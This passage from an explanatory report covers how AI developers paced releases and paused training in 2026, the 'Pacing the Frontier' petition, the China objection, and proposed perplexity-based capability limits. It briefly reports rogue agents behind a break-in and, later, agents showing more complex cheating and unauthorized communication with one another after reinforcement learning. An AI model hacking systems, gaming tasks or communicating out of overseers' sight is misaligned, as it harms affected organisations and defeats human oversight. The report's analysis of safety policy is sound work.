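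At Anthropic, the interval between releases of its most capable models grew from 9 weeks to 22. The pauses in training may have contributed to this apparent slowdown, but the long interval began six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and the government intervened during it. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Later models went through a federal review whose rules are secret, so some of the gaps in the table may reflect officials' decisions.

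In the autumn, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google may have been taking advantage of its competitors' pauses, as Guidant's rivals seem to have done after Guidant recalled heart devices. It may equally have been following a schedule set before July. There is no public plan to compare the releases with.

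Astra is the clearest candidate for a delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. It had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether any delay lasted a few days or several weeks. Any delay was a response to OpenAI's own test results and perhaps to its own incident.

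A plan that a developer published before OpenAI's July 21 disclosure is better evidence of whether the developer slowed down. Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. The weights were public by August 7, when Semafor described the model as open. Moonshot therefore did not abandon the release after the disclosure or postpone it by more than about 11 days. This is only one case, and Moonshot had less than a week to change its plan.

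### The petition on pacing

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later if AI began to automate AI research faster than people could understand or control the results, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

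The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Dom's *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* notes that Altman did not sign, although he said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

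*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made by a GitHub user on the first day, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 were from elsewhere, so the list is almost no evidence of opinion at SpaceX's AI unit or at Chinese developers.

Dom describes the petition as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which probably attracted signatures, but the concern was older. Axios reported that Anthropic had called on June 4 for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. The petition is also mainly about the automation of AI research, a different hazard from the one OpenAI disclosed.

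Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the petition with the pauses. It cannot explain the earliest ones, because OpenAI had restricted its research and Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests before the petition appeared. It may have made later pauses easier by showing managers that many employees and some leaders at competing companies also favored restraint.

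### Whether a company can slow down alone

The petition rests on the argument that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down on its own. Anthropic had argued much the same in February, when it stopped implying that it would pause alone. According to The Decoder, the signatories agreed that the tools for coordination did not yet exist, though they differed on other matters.

The events of August partly contradict this argument. OpenAI paused some of its training without a public commitment from Anthropic to do the same, and it still released a model in early September that Axios describes as a major advance. Developers can evidently stop part of their work for a few weeks without serious harm. Pausing may even help them commercially. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause.

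But a two-week pause is a poor test of the slowdowns the petition concerns, which could last much longer. Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long the companies' efforts lasted. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them more to lose by falling behind. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same week, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that both companies were racing and neither was acting responsibly.

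Critics also questioned how the companies had made their decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. Rivals can't rely much on a pause that a company starts, defines and ends by itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that pacing requires only enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not a fixed delay, and that OpenAI's pause could be a guide for the future.

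### The objection about China

The Trump administration objects that American restraint would help China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. NIST reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. This gap can't be converted into months of progress, and the test covered only hacking. Still, the gap is large enough that American developers would have been unlikely to lose their lead in hacking by pausing for a few weeks to repair their test environments. The risk of losing the lead is greater in a long slowdown, especially as China's published models improve.

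The petition partly anticipates Bessent's point by calling for an international effort, which would include Chinese developers. Whether such an effort is possible depends on whether each country could check that the other was complying. If Bessent is right that China would never agree, the petition's tools would be of little use between countries, but they could still help American companies restrain each other.

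The objection also applies to some precautions more than others. Checking old records hardly slows a developer in its competition with China, and repairing a faulty test environment slows it only a little more. An American company could have done everything Anthropic did in the last week of July without accepting that the country should slow down.

### Proposals in November and December

OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on November 30. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people)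 than give up human control.

Such limits require a common measure of ability. Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among 10 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement might forbid developers to train models below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

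Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

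That last criticism matters because a limit based only on perplexity could steer developers towards the kind of training that may have made the July break-in more likely. After the incident, OpenAI found that rates of complex cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had risen during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model mainly responsible.

The proposals came more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and Astra's abilities and recent rapid progress are at least as likely as the disclosure to have prompted them. Neither company had committed to a limit by December 5. Anthropic had said in August that it wanted a pacing mechanism that was lawful, verifiable and effective. The lawsuit accusing the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down gives them a reason to take the legal requirement seriously.

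If developers adopted limits like these, a rival's failure could affect them more directly than it did in July, when Anthropic could decide for itself what OpenAI's failure implied for its own work. An accident at one company would be evidence about whether that kind of safeguard was adequate, and the others might have to address that evidence before passing the next limit.
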